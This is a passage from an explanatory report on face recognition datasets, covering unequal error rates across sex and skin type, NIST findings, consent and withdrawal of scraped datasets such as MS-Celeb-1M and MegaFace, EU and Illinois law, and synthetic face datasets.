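Some later datasets improved the balance of the sexes more than the balance of skin tones. For their 2018 study Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined two of them using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. IJB-A's makers had deliberately chosen people from many parts of the world, yet 79.6% of its subjects had lighter skin and only 24.6% were women. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4%, or about 22 of its 500 people. In Adience, a set of Flickr photographs, 52.0% of the people were women, but 86.2% had lighter skin. Women make up 40.3% of the people in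 VGGFace2's training images (3,477 of 8,631).

### Skewed tests, skewed training and unequal errors

A test is skewed if some groups supply few of its pairs, and training data is skewed if some groups supply few of its faces. If a model fails more often with one group than with another, researchers call the difference a demographic differential. These are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. A model can work equally well for every group on a skewed test, and a model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still make more mistakes with women.

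A skewed test can hide unequal errors. Suppose 90% of the pairs come from one group, for which a program gets 0.1% wrong, and 10% come from another, for which it gets 1% wrong:

overall error rate = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

A program with an error rate of 0.1% on one group of people and 1% on another would have an overall accuracy of 99.81% if 90% of the pairs came from the first group. That is about the same as the best models get on LFW. On 6,000 pairs, it would make five or six errors on the 5,400 pairs from the larger group and six on the 600 from the smaller one.

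Reporting error rates separately for each group doesn't help much if a group is small. If a program makes no errors on 300 pairs, its true error rate could still be nearly 1%, since a program with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

LFW's impostor pairs include especially few useful cases because the LFW team picked the two people in each pair at random. Only about 198 of the 3,000 impostor pairs show two women. If 8.47% of the images show Black people, about 22 pairs would show two Black people, and if the share is 4%, about five would. These estimates assume that Black people make up the same share of the people as of the images. A program with no false matches on 22 pairs could still have a false match rate (FMR) of almost 13%.

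Even a balanced test can hide a difference if it reports only accuracy. Take the ten genuine and ten impostor scores from the example in the first section and call them group A. For group B, suppose the program gives every pair eight points more. At a threshold of 55, the results are:

| Group | FMR | False non-match rate (FNMR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 80% |

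The accuracy is the same for both groups, but people in group B are more likely to match a stranger, and people in group A are more likely to fail to match themselves. Group B is therefore worse off if the police are searching for a suspect, and group A if the program unlocks a phone.

### Audits and purpose-built tests

The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from a different task. Gender Shades tested gender classification, not recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of members of parliament, nearly half of them women and nearly half of them darker-skinned, and ran them through three commercial programs that labelled each face male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. (Gebru and colleagues later gave the second figure as 33%.)

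A program that mistakes a woman for a man may still recognise her in another photograph, so 34.7% is not a recognition error rate. But Raji and Fried report that later audits also found disparities in verification and identification.

Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) tests recognition directly. According to *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (2022), it covers four ethnic groups, each with about 3,000 people and 10,000 images. The two different people in an impostor pair always come from the same group, so a model can't use ethnicity to tell them apart. RFW has 24,000 pairs in all, and each group has about as many as the whole of LFW. But RFW doesn't label people by sex, so researchers can't use it to compare, say, Black women with Black men.

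Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) is balanced by sex as well as ethnicity, with 100 men and 100 women from each of four ethnic groups and 25 pictures of each person. Its makers took the faces from VGGFace2. *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) explains that they first ran a program that guesses ethnicity from names, then programs that guess ethnicity and sex from faces, and then checked the results by hand. This process may have left out people whose names or faces are unusual for their group.

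BFW is also too small to test strict thresholds. The 100 people in a subgroup can form only 4,950 different pairs. Those are enough pairs to expect about ten false matches at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 500, but too few to measure much lower rates.

Dooley and colleagues compared face recognition programs with people. They built a set of 2,545 celebrities from LFW and CelebA, using CelebA because LFW had too few people with dark skin. Their test had 901 identification questions and 905 verification questions, divided among 12 combinations of sex and skin type. Everyone in a question had the same sex and skin type, and the researchers removed questions that could be answered from a background or a sports jersey.

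The 545 human participants and the academic models they were compared with both did better with men and with lighter-skinned faces, by similar margins. People also did better with faces of their own sex and skin type. The commercial programs made so few mistakes that Dooley and colleagues couldn't measure any major difference between groups. But each combination of sex and skin type had only about 75 verification questions, and a program with an error rate of nearly 4% could get them all right by luck.

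### What has NIST found?

NIST can measure rarer errors because it has access to millions of government photographs. In 2019, it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that most of the algorithms had different error rates for different demographic groups. In one-to-one comparisons, the false match rate for Asian and African American faces was often 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces.

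NIST has continued the tests. Its *FRTE Demographics* measures the false match rate (FMR) using pairs of good portraits, each pair showing two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of three in 100,000, then compares the rates across five regions, five age groups and both sexes. To measure missed matches, it compares portraits with lower-quality photographs taken at airports.

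One-to-many searches produce some of the largest differences in error rates between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a gallery of 349,746 people photographed at border crossings. NIST searches it with photographs from visa-like applications. Many of these photographs show people who aren't in the gallery, and NIST counts how often searching for them returns somebody anyway. NIST has no records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead, choosing countries with little recent immigration from other continents.

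In the examples NIST highlights, searches for East Asian women returned a false match about 200 times as often as searches for East European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. These gaps depend heavily on the algorithm. With another one, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

The make-up of the gallery also affects these figures. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A woman from East Asia therefore has more chances to match a stranger who resembles her. If false matches occur only within a group, dividing by the size of each group gives a rough rate per comparison:

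- East Asian women: 200 ÷ (94,115 ÷ 27,994) ≈ 59 times the rate for East European women
- West African women: 19 ÷ (10,675 ÷ 27,994) ≈ 50 times

On this estimate, most of the difference between 200 and 19 comes from the gallery. These numbers are approximate, because false matches sometimes cross group boundaries and some algorithms don't treat a search as a series of separate comparisons. But they support NIST's warning that the search results don't carry over to other galleries, and they suggest that a gallery with few people from a group can make a serious weakness look mild.

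The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved mistaken face matches. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant, so the police could have caught the false match. Nobody knows how many face searches the police ran, so we can't calculate an error rate from these arrests.

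Better evidence of unequal treatment comes from Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from the people pictured, as FHIBE, a consent-based dataset, had done in 2025. Elected politicians in Brazil declare their race or colour to the electoral court, using the same categories as the census. One category is *parda*, which 45.3% of Brazilians chose in 2022. The paper keeps the Portuguese word because "mixed-race", unlike *parda*, implies something about a person's ancestry.

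Self-declared labels don't depend on a stranger's guess, but Diano and colleagues acknowledge that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what politicians declare. Two people who look alike may also choose different categories. The labels are therefore more useful for identifying which communities bear the errors than for identifying which physical features cause them.

The benchmark compares 547,519 video frames of 5,103 politicians with a gallery of 70,861 official portraits. A program selected the frames by similarity, and people then reviewed every one, restoring correct faces that the program had rejected. Diano and colleagues tested one model and divided the frames into three levels of difficulty:

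| Level | Frames | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 27,426 | 19.10% |
| All | 547,519 | 95.41% |

The hard frames are 5% of the total but account for 88% of the errors. On the easy and medium frames, the model did almost equally well with every group. On the hard ones, it did best with white politicians, followed by Black and *parda* politicians, and worst with those in the "yellow" (East Asian) and indigenous categories.

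Diano and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider group differences together with image quality. That is sensible, but their measure of difficulty isn't independent of the model's performance. They call a frame hard if its embedding's similarity to the person's portrait is 0.30 or less, and easy if it is at least 0.60. The hard frames are therefore the ones that a model of this kind already fails to match. If a model gives one group lower scores in equally clear pictures, more of that group's frames will count as hard, and comparing groups within each difficulty level will hide part of the difference.

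The results for the smallest groups are also unstable. Indigenous politicians were among the worst recognised in the hard frames when the gallery included everyone being searched for, but they had the highest accuracy when some people were missing from it. In the 2022 census, 0.6% of Brazilians were indigenous and 0.4% were "yellow". If the politicians matched those shares, about 31 would be indigenous and 20 "yellow".

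In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) question the treatment of "Indian" as one group in RFW and BFW, since people's appearance varies greatly across the country. IndicFairFace has 7,200 images, with 100 of men and 100 of women for each of India's 36 states and territories. Where a state had too few pictures, Mohsin's team made up the number with flipped, rotated or recoloured copies. A larger version adds 7,200 more recoloured copies, for a total of 14,400 images.

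The pictures have labels for state and sex but not for identity, so researchers can't use them to test face recognition. Mohsin and colleagues used them to test models that connect pictures with text. When they searched for an "Indian person", pictures from a few states, including Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, dominated the top 500 results. They then adjusted the embeddings to remove information about states, which made the results more even. How much this helped with pictures of women is unclear, because their table reports that one measure of imbalance fell by as much as 437%, and a measure that can't go below zero can't fall by more than 100%.

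### Would balanced data make the errors equal?

Under-representation in training data is a plausible cause of unequal false matches, and NIST lists it as one possibility. A model trained on few faces from a group has few examples from which to learn how its members differ. The algorithms developed in Asia fit this explanation if their developers trained them on more Asian faces, but NIST did not test this, and those algorithms may have differed in other ways.

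*FairFace* (2019) provides direct evidence from a related task, classifying people by race. It introduced a dataset balanced by race, sex and age, and compared programs trained on different datasets. On photographs from Twitter, a program trained on LFWA+, a version of LFW with added labels, correctly classified 96.5% of white faces and 28.4% of other faces. A program trained on FairFace correctly classified 89.9% and 54.8%. The more balanced data reduced the gap from about 68 to 35 percentage points. The FairFace program correctly classified only 30.5% of Latino faces, perhaps partly because "Latino" describes people of very varied appearance.

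Researchers found that training on equal numbers of men and women did not equalise recognition accuracy between the sexes either. They trained networks on seven versions of VGGFace2, ranging from all men to all women. To make one balanced version, they removed 1,677 randomly chosen men and 537,114 pictures of them, leaving 3,477 people and 1,291,873 images of each sex.

*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) identifies two reasons why recognition was less accurate for women. Pictures of two different women tended to get higher similarity scores than pictures of two different men, and two pictures of the same woman tended to get lower scores than two pictures of the same man. The pattern held for African American, Asian and white faces. This is worse than what happened with group B, whose scores all moved in the same direction, because it increases the overlap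 between genuine and impostor scores, and moving the threshold can't reduce that overlap.

The gap between women and men remained when the researchers used only neutral expressions, only level heads, or only faces without hair or a hat over the forehead. The forehead test did not rule out hairstyle as the main cause, because hair can also cover the cheeks and the sides of the face. When researchers later compared images with equal amounts of visible face, women's false non-match rate was no longer higher than men's. Hair seems to explain many of the missed matches, but not why programs score two different women as more similar than two different men.

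Lighting and camera position can also cause missed matches. NIST gives the examples of a dark-skinned person in an underexposed photograph, a fair-skinned person in an overexposed one, and a very tall or short person photographed by a camera that nobody has adjusted. In these cases, better photography may help more than retraining the model. Better photography would help less with false matches, which NIST finds even in excellent pictures, mainly because the two people look alike.

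The evidence therefore favours different remedies for different errors. More varied training data may reduce false matches, while better photographs should reduce missed matches. Balanced tests are useful for both, because they can reveal a gap even if balanced training doesn't close it.

An organisation that can't retrain its model can still raise the threshold to protect the group with the most false matches. A system usually can't choose a different threshold for each person, so the higher one applies to everybody. In the example with groups A and B, raising the threshold from 55 to 60 would cut group B's FMR from 30% to 20% without rejecting any more of its genuine pairs, but group A's FNMR would rise from 20% to 30%.

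## What followed when consent was questioned?

In 2019, activists and reporters began telling people that their faces were in web-scraped datasets, and the makers of several well-known datasets stopped distributing them. Researchers still use some of the copies that remained in circulation. The European Union has since banned one kind of face scraping, but the ban probably doesn't cover most research datasets. Some newer datasets show people who gave consent, but these are small. Others show synthetic faces, most of which come from programs trained on scraped photographs.

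### What nobody asked

FERET's volunteers signed a release, but researchers who scraped photos from the web did not ask the people pictured whether a program could measure their faces, who could have copies, or what should happen if they changed their minds. Many of those people never learned that they were in a dataset.

Jillian York, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, learned from a friend in February 2019 that her face was in IJB-C, the US intelligence programme's test set. Murgia (2019) reports in *Who's using your face?* that the set held nearly a dozen pictures of her from 2008 to 2015. About half were stills from videos of her talks, some of them on digital privacy, and two showed her joking with friends at closed meetings. York said she was more shocked by how the pictures were used than by the copying. Companies that supplied police forces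 in China, India, Britain and the United States had used the IJB datasets.

The friend was Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher who had collected more than 300 face datasets and found about 5,000 papers that cited them. He told Murgia that nobody can get out of a dataset once other people have downloaded it.

One reason not to ask for consent is that people behave differently when they know they are being photographed. Terry Boult, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, photographed about 1,700 students on campus without their knowledge in 2012 and 2013. He wanted scarves, hats and faces bent over phones, and he told Murgia that even LFW's photos "aren't that wild" because the people in them know the photographer is there. This extends the Berkeley group's argument, since if the best test pictures show people behaving naturally, asking first makes the pictures worse. But researchers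 can also ask afterwards and delete the pictures of anyone who refuses, which would preserve the natural behaviour in the rest.

### Were they public figures?

Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had pictures of about 100,000 people whom its makers called celebrities. Harvey (2021), in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, says most were American and British actors. He also searched their Wikipedia descriptions for the word "journalist" and found 798 people, less than 1% of the total, with 69,219 images. The word also fits famous television presenters, so the count doesn't show how many of the 798 were little known.

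Harvey lists 24 artists, writers, officials and activists as examples, several of them critics of surveillance. Microsoft distributed pictures of eight of them, including the journalist Glenn Greenwald (86 images), the film-maker Laura Poitras (104) and the security expert Bruce Schneier (107). The other 16, including York, the author Shoshana Zuboff and the former US consumer protection official Julie Brill, appeared only by name on Microsoft's longer list of a million people. Press reports confused the two groups. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the set contained the faces of Brill and the journalist Kim Zetter, but Harvey's table gives no images for either.

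Being on the list still mattered, because Microsoft meant it as a guide to whose pictures researchers should collect next. One team with members from SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, used the names as search terms and added about seven million images of 285,000 more people. Harvey thinks people on the list more likely than not ended up in somebody's training data, which is plausible, but he doesn't show it for any of the 16.

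The public-figure defence is strongest for people such as heads of state, whose faces almost everyone knows, and weak for somebody known only within a profession. A reporter who publishes articles under her own name has not agreed to help machines pick her out of a crowd, and she may have sources to protect. IJB-C weakened the defence further by including people with "diverse occupations" to avoid a celebrity-only test. This made the test more representative but brought in people with less reason to expect the attention.

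### Did a licence amount to permission?

The University of Washington described MegaFace's pictures as "licensed under Creative Commons". But the photographers had granted those licences, often years before anyone thought of using the pictures for face recognition.

Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of the New York Times traced some of the people pictured for *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (2019). A mother in Evanston, Illinois, had joined Flickr in 2005, uploaded pictures of her children Chloe and Jasper in Halloween costumes, and largely forgotten the account. Chloe Papa, by then 19, said she wished the researchers had asked her first. A 15-year-old in Las Vegas appeared in the dataset as a toddler because his uncle had posted family reunion pictures. Chris Scheufele, a web developer, didn't mind, and said that people who publish pictures should expect others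 to scrape them. When the reporters asked about the people in his photographs, he said he hadn't talked to his wife about it.

The photographers' licence conditions weren't met either. Harvey analysed the larger training set that the university added to MegaFace's original million faces. The set has 4,753,320 faces in 3,311,471 photographs from 48,383 Flickr accounts. The licences all required credit to the photographer, which Harvey says nobody gave, and those on 69% of the photographs barred commercial use. The university said it had kept a number linking each photograph to its Flickr account in order to honour the licences. Those numbers also made the people pictured easier to identify, and Hill and Krolik used them to find the families.

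Yahoo, which had supplied the photographs, distributed links instead of image files so that people could remove a photograph from the collection by deleting it. The Washington team downloaded the photographs and passed on copies, which remained in circulation even if the owners deleted the originals.

### Does research use justify it?

Researchers have a good reason to share face data, because they can't compare methods fairly without shared pictures, as FERET's organisers found in the 1990s. Karl Ricanek, a professor who built two public face datasets, told Murgia that he worried more about Google and Facebook than about governments. Those companies hold billions of their users' pictures, and without public datasets few others could work in the field.

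This supports sharing data with researchers, but MegaFace was open to almost anyone. When the New York Times asked for access, the university granted it within a minute. The terms allowed only "noncommercial research and educational purposes", yet Harvey found download requests from Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of Clearview AI, a company that sells searches of scraped faces. A request doesn't prove that the data went into a product. NtechLab is a Russian company whose software people have used to identify strangers on the subway. It said it had deleted MegaFace after the university's competition and had never trained its main algorithm on it, but outsiders can't easily check either claim.

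### The withdrawals

| Dataset | When it went | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | April or May 2019 | The research challenge was over, and the employee who ran the site had left |
| DukeMTMC (video of students at Duke University) | April to June 2019 | One of its makers apologised for breaking research ethics rules |
| MegaFace | June 2020 | The challenge was over, and upkeep was too much work |
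| WebFace42M | After December 2024 | Unknown |

Microsoft never said that it removed MS-Celeb-1M because of the criticism. Fortune (2019) quotes a statement that the site "was intended for academic purposes" and that its manager no longer worked at Microsoft. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, still treat the removal as a response to ethical concerns. They point out that it came days after a critical report, and that the end of a competition isn't a common reason to remove a dataset. The second point is stronger, because the first depends on their dating the removal to April, and the download links seem to have stopped working only in late May, more than five weeks after Murgia's article.

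The University of Washington also did not mention the criticism when it stopped distributing MegaFace, eight months after the New York Times report. WebFace42M is the least clear case. Its official download site has gone offline, but outsiders cannot tell whether the data was withdrawn deliberately or the site went down for another reason, such as a lapsed web address or the end of a grant.

DukeMTMC's makers had at least tried to tell people, by putting up posters around the area they filmed. No student asked to be left out, which may mean that nobody objected or that few students read the posters.

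### Where the withdrawn pictures went

Kenny Peng and his colleagues at Princeton wanted to know whether withdrawing a dataset stops people from using it. They listed 54 datasets of faces and people, then chose LFW because it was widely cited and old enough to follow over time, and MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC because they were the most cited of the withdrawn datasets. They looked up papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it, such as a cleaned copy. Peng then read a sample of these papers and recorded which had used the data.

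| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derived datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |

The sample included 946 different papers. In the papers published in 2020, after both withdrawals, researchers had used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so the full totals would be roughly 270 and 365. Some of them had probably run their experiments before the withdrawals, since papers can take a year to appear, but that delay can't explain use that continued for years. Dai and colleagues based their main experiment in November 2026 on MS1MV3, a cleaned set of 5.2 million images from MS-Celeb-1M.

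The data survived partly because people had copied it. By 10 June 2019, somebody had put MS-Celeb-1M on a file-sharing network, and users had downloaded it 44 times. That year, Imperial College London and the software project InsightFace offered 25 gigabytes of faces from MS-Celeb-1M for a new competition, with prize money from Huawei and another company. In November, Microsoft's own researchers described training a program on the dataset, which they called "publicly available", and put a smaller version online.

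Derived datasets spread the pictures further. Peng and colleagues found that 21 of 41 derivatives served a new application, such as recognising people in masks. People who want to check whether face recognition treats groups fairly have also relied on derivatives. Racial Faces in the Wild, which researchers use to look for unequal error rates, takes its pictures from MS-Celeb-1M, and Balanced Faces in the Wild takes its pictures from VGGFace2. The makers of both source datasets have withdrawn them.

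A trained model is even harder to recall, because deleting the pictures does not remove what the model learned from them. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 offered their models under licences that allow commercial use. It is unclear whether the restriction on the pictures extends to the models. Peng and colleagues also read 14 online discussions of this question, in which some developers said that almost everyone ignores such restrictions, though the researchers describe this evidence as anecdotal.

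### LFW's second career

LFW has not been withdrawn as MS-Celeb-1M was, though nobody asked the people in it for consent either. Peng and colleagues describe a different problem with LFW, a change in how it was used after its release. They compared archived copies of its results page and found that companies had submitted 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 (8%) and 41 of the 49 added after 2016 (84%).

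In 2010, the best program that trained on outside data scored 84.5% on LFW, so few companies had a score worth advertising. As accuracy rose, LFW became useful in marketing, and Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems whose makers advertised their LFW results. They call this production use, but a company can submit a score without selling the program that produced it.

LFW's makers never issued a licence. In 2019 they added a warning to the website about commercial products and groups missing from the dataset, but it has no legal force. When they released LFW in 2007, they had presented its pictures as an advance in diversity, and the pictures were more diverse than studio portraits. The dataset had hardly changed by 2019, but people had begun to compare it with the general public instead.

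### What science loses

Withdrawing a dataset makes it harder to check work that depended on it. Dai and colleagues' work on familiar people, for example, used WebFace42M and pictures from MS-Celeb-1M. Only a researcher who kept old copies and disregards the withdrawals can repeat the experiment.

Poor record-keeping adds to the problem. Peng and colleagues looked for 38 of the datasets, but couldn't find three and found two others only in an internet archive. Of 60 papers they sampled, six gave a web address or other directions to the data. In 42 of 446 cases, they couldn't tell which dataset a citation referred to. MS-Celeb-1M's licence disappeared with its website, so anyone who finds a copy today has no official statement of the conditions of use.

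Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, whose own name is on Microsoft's longer list, criticized these datasets but argued that people need to be able to study the data behind everyday systems without repeating the harm. The obvious compromise is to keep the pictures but control who sees them, as NIST does with FERET. Peng and colleagues recommend that makers state when and why they withdraw a dataset, keep its documents online, and decide on access case by case where the risk is high. They also want conferences to check whether papers rely on withdrawn data. Dataset makers told them that the work already earns little credit and that more duties might discourage people from doing it. That worry is fair, but the same duties might also discourage careless collecting.

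### Does the EU ban cover research datasets?

The EU's AI Act prohibits the use of AI to build or enlarge face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from websites or security cameras. The ban, in Article 5(1)(e), has applied since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), it applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

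- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
- The aim is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
- The system gathers the faces by untargeted scraping.
- The faces come from the internet or security cameras.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the ban on untargeted scraping, though only the courts can settle its meaning. In its reading, scraping is untargeted if it collects as much as possible without focusing on particular people or groups. The ban covers databases that can be used for face recognition, even if they also serve other purposes. Scraping without AI falls outside the ban.

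MegaFace's makers collected whatever faces they found, so their scraping looks untargeted. MS-Celeb-1M's makers searched for named people, which looks more targeted, though a list of a million names makes that description doubtful. In both cases, an ordinary download script might not count as an AI system, but a face detector used to select the pictures probably would.

Research datasets can avoid the ban in two other ways. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines also exclude databases of faces used to train or test models if nobody identifies the people in them. MegaFace might qualify because it has no names, but MS-Celeb-1M sorts its pictures by person. CMS, a law firm, reads the guidelines more broadly and says a company breaks the ban if it collects millions of social media photographs without consent to train recognition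 models. A university's non-commercial dataset therefore probably falls outside the ban, but a company that scrapes faces for its own product runs a real risk of breaking it.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as data about ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This may help them test for unequal error rates, but safeguards apply, and the change does not generally permit scraping faces.

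### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more for most datasets, because it covers personal data whether or not anyone uses AI to collect it. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data. It becomes biometric data, which is subject to stricter rules, when somebody processes it to identify the person uniquely, as a recognition model does when it computes an embedding.

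Regulators have enforced these rules against Clearview AI. Italy and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulators found that Clearview had no lawful basis for processing the faces and had failed to respect people's rights to see and delete their data. The Commission also states in its guidelines that posting a picture on social media isn't consent to its inclusion in a recognition database, which directly counters the defence that the photographs were already public.

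These cases were against a company that sold searches. The GDPR is less strict about research, and permits it with biometric data if EU or national law provides a basis and the researchers adopt safeguards. It also has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but a press agency's picture of a politician or a relative's picture of a child hardly fits. A European university could probably build a dataset with consent or tightly restricted access under these rules, but releasing ten million scraped faces to the public would be much harder to justify.

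### Illinois and the Flickr photographs

American law gives most people in these datasets little recourse. The main exception is Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 bars private organisations from collecting scans of a person's face geometry without consent. Faye Jones, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Hill and Krolik that the Act doesn't cover photographs but should cover scans of them, and that people can claim $1,000 for each use, or $5,000 if it was reckless.

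The reporters estimated that MegaFace included between 6,000 and 13,000 people from Illinois. A company that used each of their faces once would owe between $6 million and $65 million. Legal experts thought the total could exceed a billion dollars, which would require at least 16 companies owing $65 million each, or several uses of each face. In 2024, Illinois reduced the potential liability by amending the Act to limit each person to one claim for repeated collection by the same company. The University of Washington said the Act didn't apply to it because it is a public institution.

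The main test of the law involved another dataset, Diversity in Faces, which IBM released in January 2019 to help researchers make face recognition fairer. It contained about a million pictures from the same Yahoo collection, with measurements of each face. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, found that it included their photographs, and in 2020 they sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the data. A federal judge in Chicago let most of the case against IBM proceed. But in October 2022 a judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon, because their staff had downloaded and handled the data outside Illinois and the law doesn't cover conduct that takes place mainly in other states.

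Copyright gives photographers another way to challenge scraping. In *Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law*, Levendowski (2022) argues that the American "fair use" exception may protect much machine learning but not companies that copy profile pictures for face surveillance. She compares their business to private subscription services, which courts seldom consider fair use, and says that scraping undercuts a growing market for licensed face pictures. The argument would help the photographer, who owns the copyright, more than the person pictured.

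### Asking first

In 2025, Sony released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it built with participants' consent. The benchmark has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the participants, who described their own characteristics and can withdraw their pictures.

FHIBE is a tool for finding bias, not for training recognition systems, and it would be too small for training anyway. WebFace42M has about 4,000 times as many images. FHIBE is large enough for some recognition tests, since its 1,981 people can form 1,961,190 pairs of different people. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, about 20 of those pairs should produce false matches, which is enough for a rough estimate. At one in a million, only about two should, which is too few.

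Building a face dataset with consent means finding, briefing and paying every participant, so costs rise with each person added, whereas scraping photos of another thousand people costs very little. Consented datasets will therefore probably remain better suited to testing than to training.

### Invented faces

In 2023, Microsoft researchers released DigiFace-1M, a training set of 1.22 million synthetic images showing 110,000 invented people. They started from 3-D scans of 511 people who had consented, combined the scans into new face shapes, and varied the hair, clothing, pose and lighting. They produced the images with computer graphics like those used in films.

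Other researchers use generators, which learn from real photographs to produce new ones. In *DCFace* (2023), Kim, Liu and colleagues compared networks trained on about half a million images of each kind:

| Training images | LFW accuracy | Average over LFW and four harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| DigiFace-1M (computer graphics) | 95.4% | 83.5% |
| DCFace (generator) | 98.6% | 89.6% |
| CASIA-WebFace (scraped photographs) | 99.4% | 94.6% |

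The network trained on DCFace made about twice as many errors as the one trained on scraped photographs, and the one trained on DigiFace-1M made about three times as many. The gap has since narrowed. *Vec2Face* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reached an average accuracy of 93.5% on the same five tests, but it needed 300,000 invented people, compared with 10,575 real ones in CASIA-WebFace. Even matching CASIA-WebFace would not mean matching the best scraped data, because WebFace42M is far larger.

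The more accurate synthetic datasets are the ones that depend on scraped faces. A training set needs many pictures of each person that differ in pose, age and lighting. To make them, a generator has to learn which differences would make the face look like a different person, and it usually learns this from a recognition model or from photographs filed by name. Those photographs, and the ones used to train the recognition model, generally come from the web. DCFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, and Vec2Face's on part of the WebFace data. DigiFace-1M avoids this by keeping one digital head and changing everything around it, but its pictures look less like real photographs.

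Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU ban does not cover AI systems that scrape faces to build generators of fictitious people, but the GDPR and copyright law still apply.

### SynthFaces

*SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the newest synthetic datasets, with 150,000 images, about ten of each invented person. The team began with about 50,000 embeddings of real faces from three existing datasets, each embedding a point on a sphere with many dimensions. They trained a program, ID-Flow, to move a random point on the sphere step by step towards the regions where real faces lie. The user can specify an age group, race and sex, so the team could request equal numbers from each group.

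Another program, Arc2Face, turned each new point into a picture. Arc2Face was trained on WebFace42M, so SynthFaces still depends on the people in that dataset. The team removed faulty pictures and faces that were too alike, which left about 15,000 of the 28,000 invented people. It then used other generators to place them in different scenes.

Karpukhin and colleagues checked whether the invented people were copies of real ones by measuring the distance from each new embedding to the nearest of the real embeddings that ID-Flow had learned from. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated, the average was 0.741 for ID-Flow, compared with 0.43 for blending real embeddings. A few of the new embeddings could still be close copies despite that average, and the comparison leaves out the two million people in WebFace42M, whose faces Arc2Face might reproduce. The researchers say they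 don't claim a formal guarantee of privacy.

They also trained a recognition network on 500,000 images from the first two steps and tested whether it missed some racial groups' genuine pairs more than others'. Their measure divides a group's false non-match rate (FNMR) by the rate for everyone:

skewed error ratio = FNMR for the group ÷ FNMR for everyone

A ratio of 1 means the group has the average error rate. The worst-off group's ratio, averaged over five tests at a false match rate of one in a thousand, was 1.097 for the SynthFaces network and 1.531 for one trained on Vec2Face images. That is a 28% reduction, not the 40% that Karpukhin and colleagues report. The two networks also differed in design and amount of training data, so the balance of the faces may not explain the whole difference.

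The ratio can also make an inaccurate system look fair. A system that rejected every genuine pair would have an FNMR of 100% for every group and a perfect ratio of 1. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that their network was less accurate overall, so some of its apparent fairness may come from making more mistakes for everyone.
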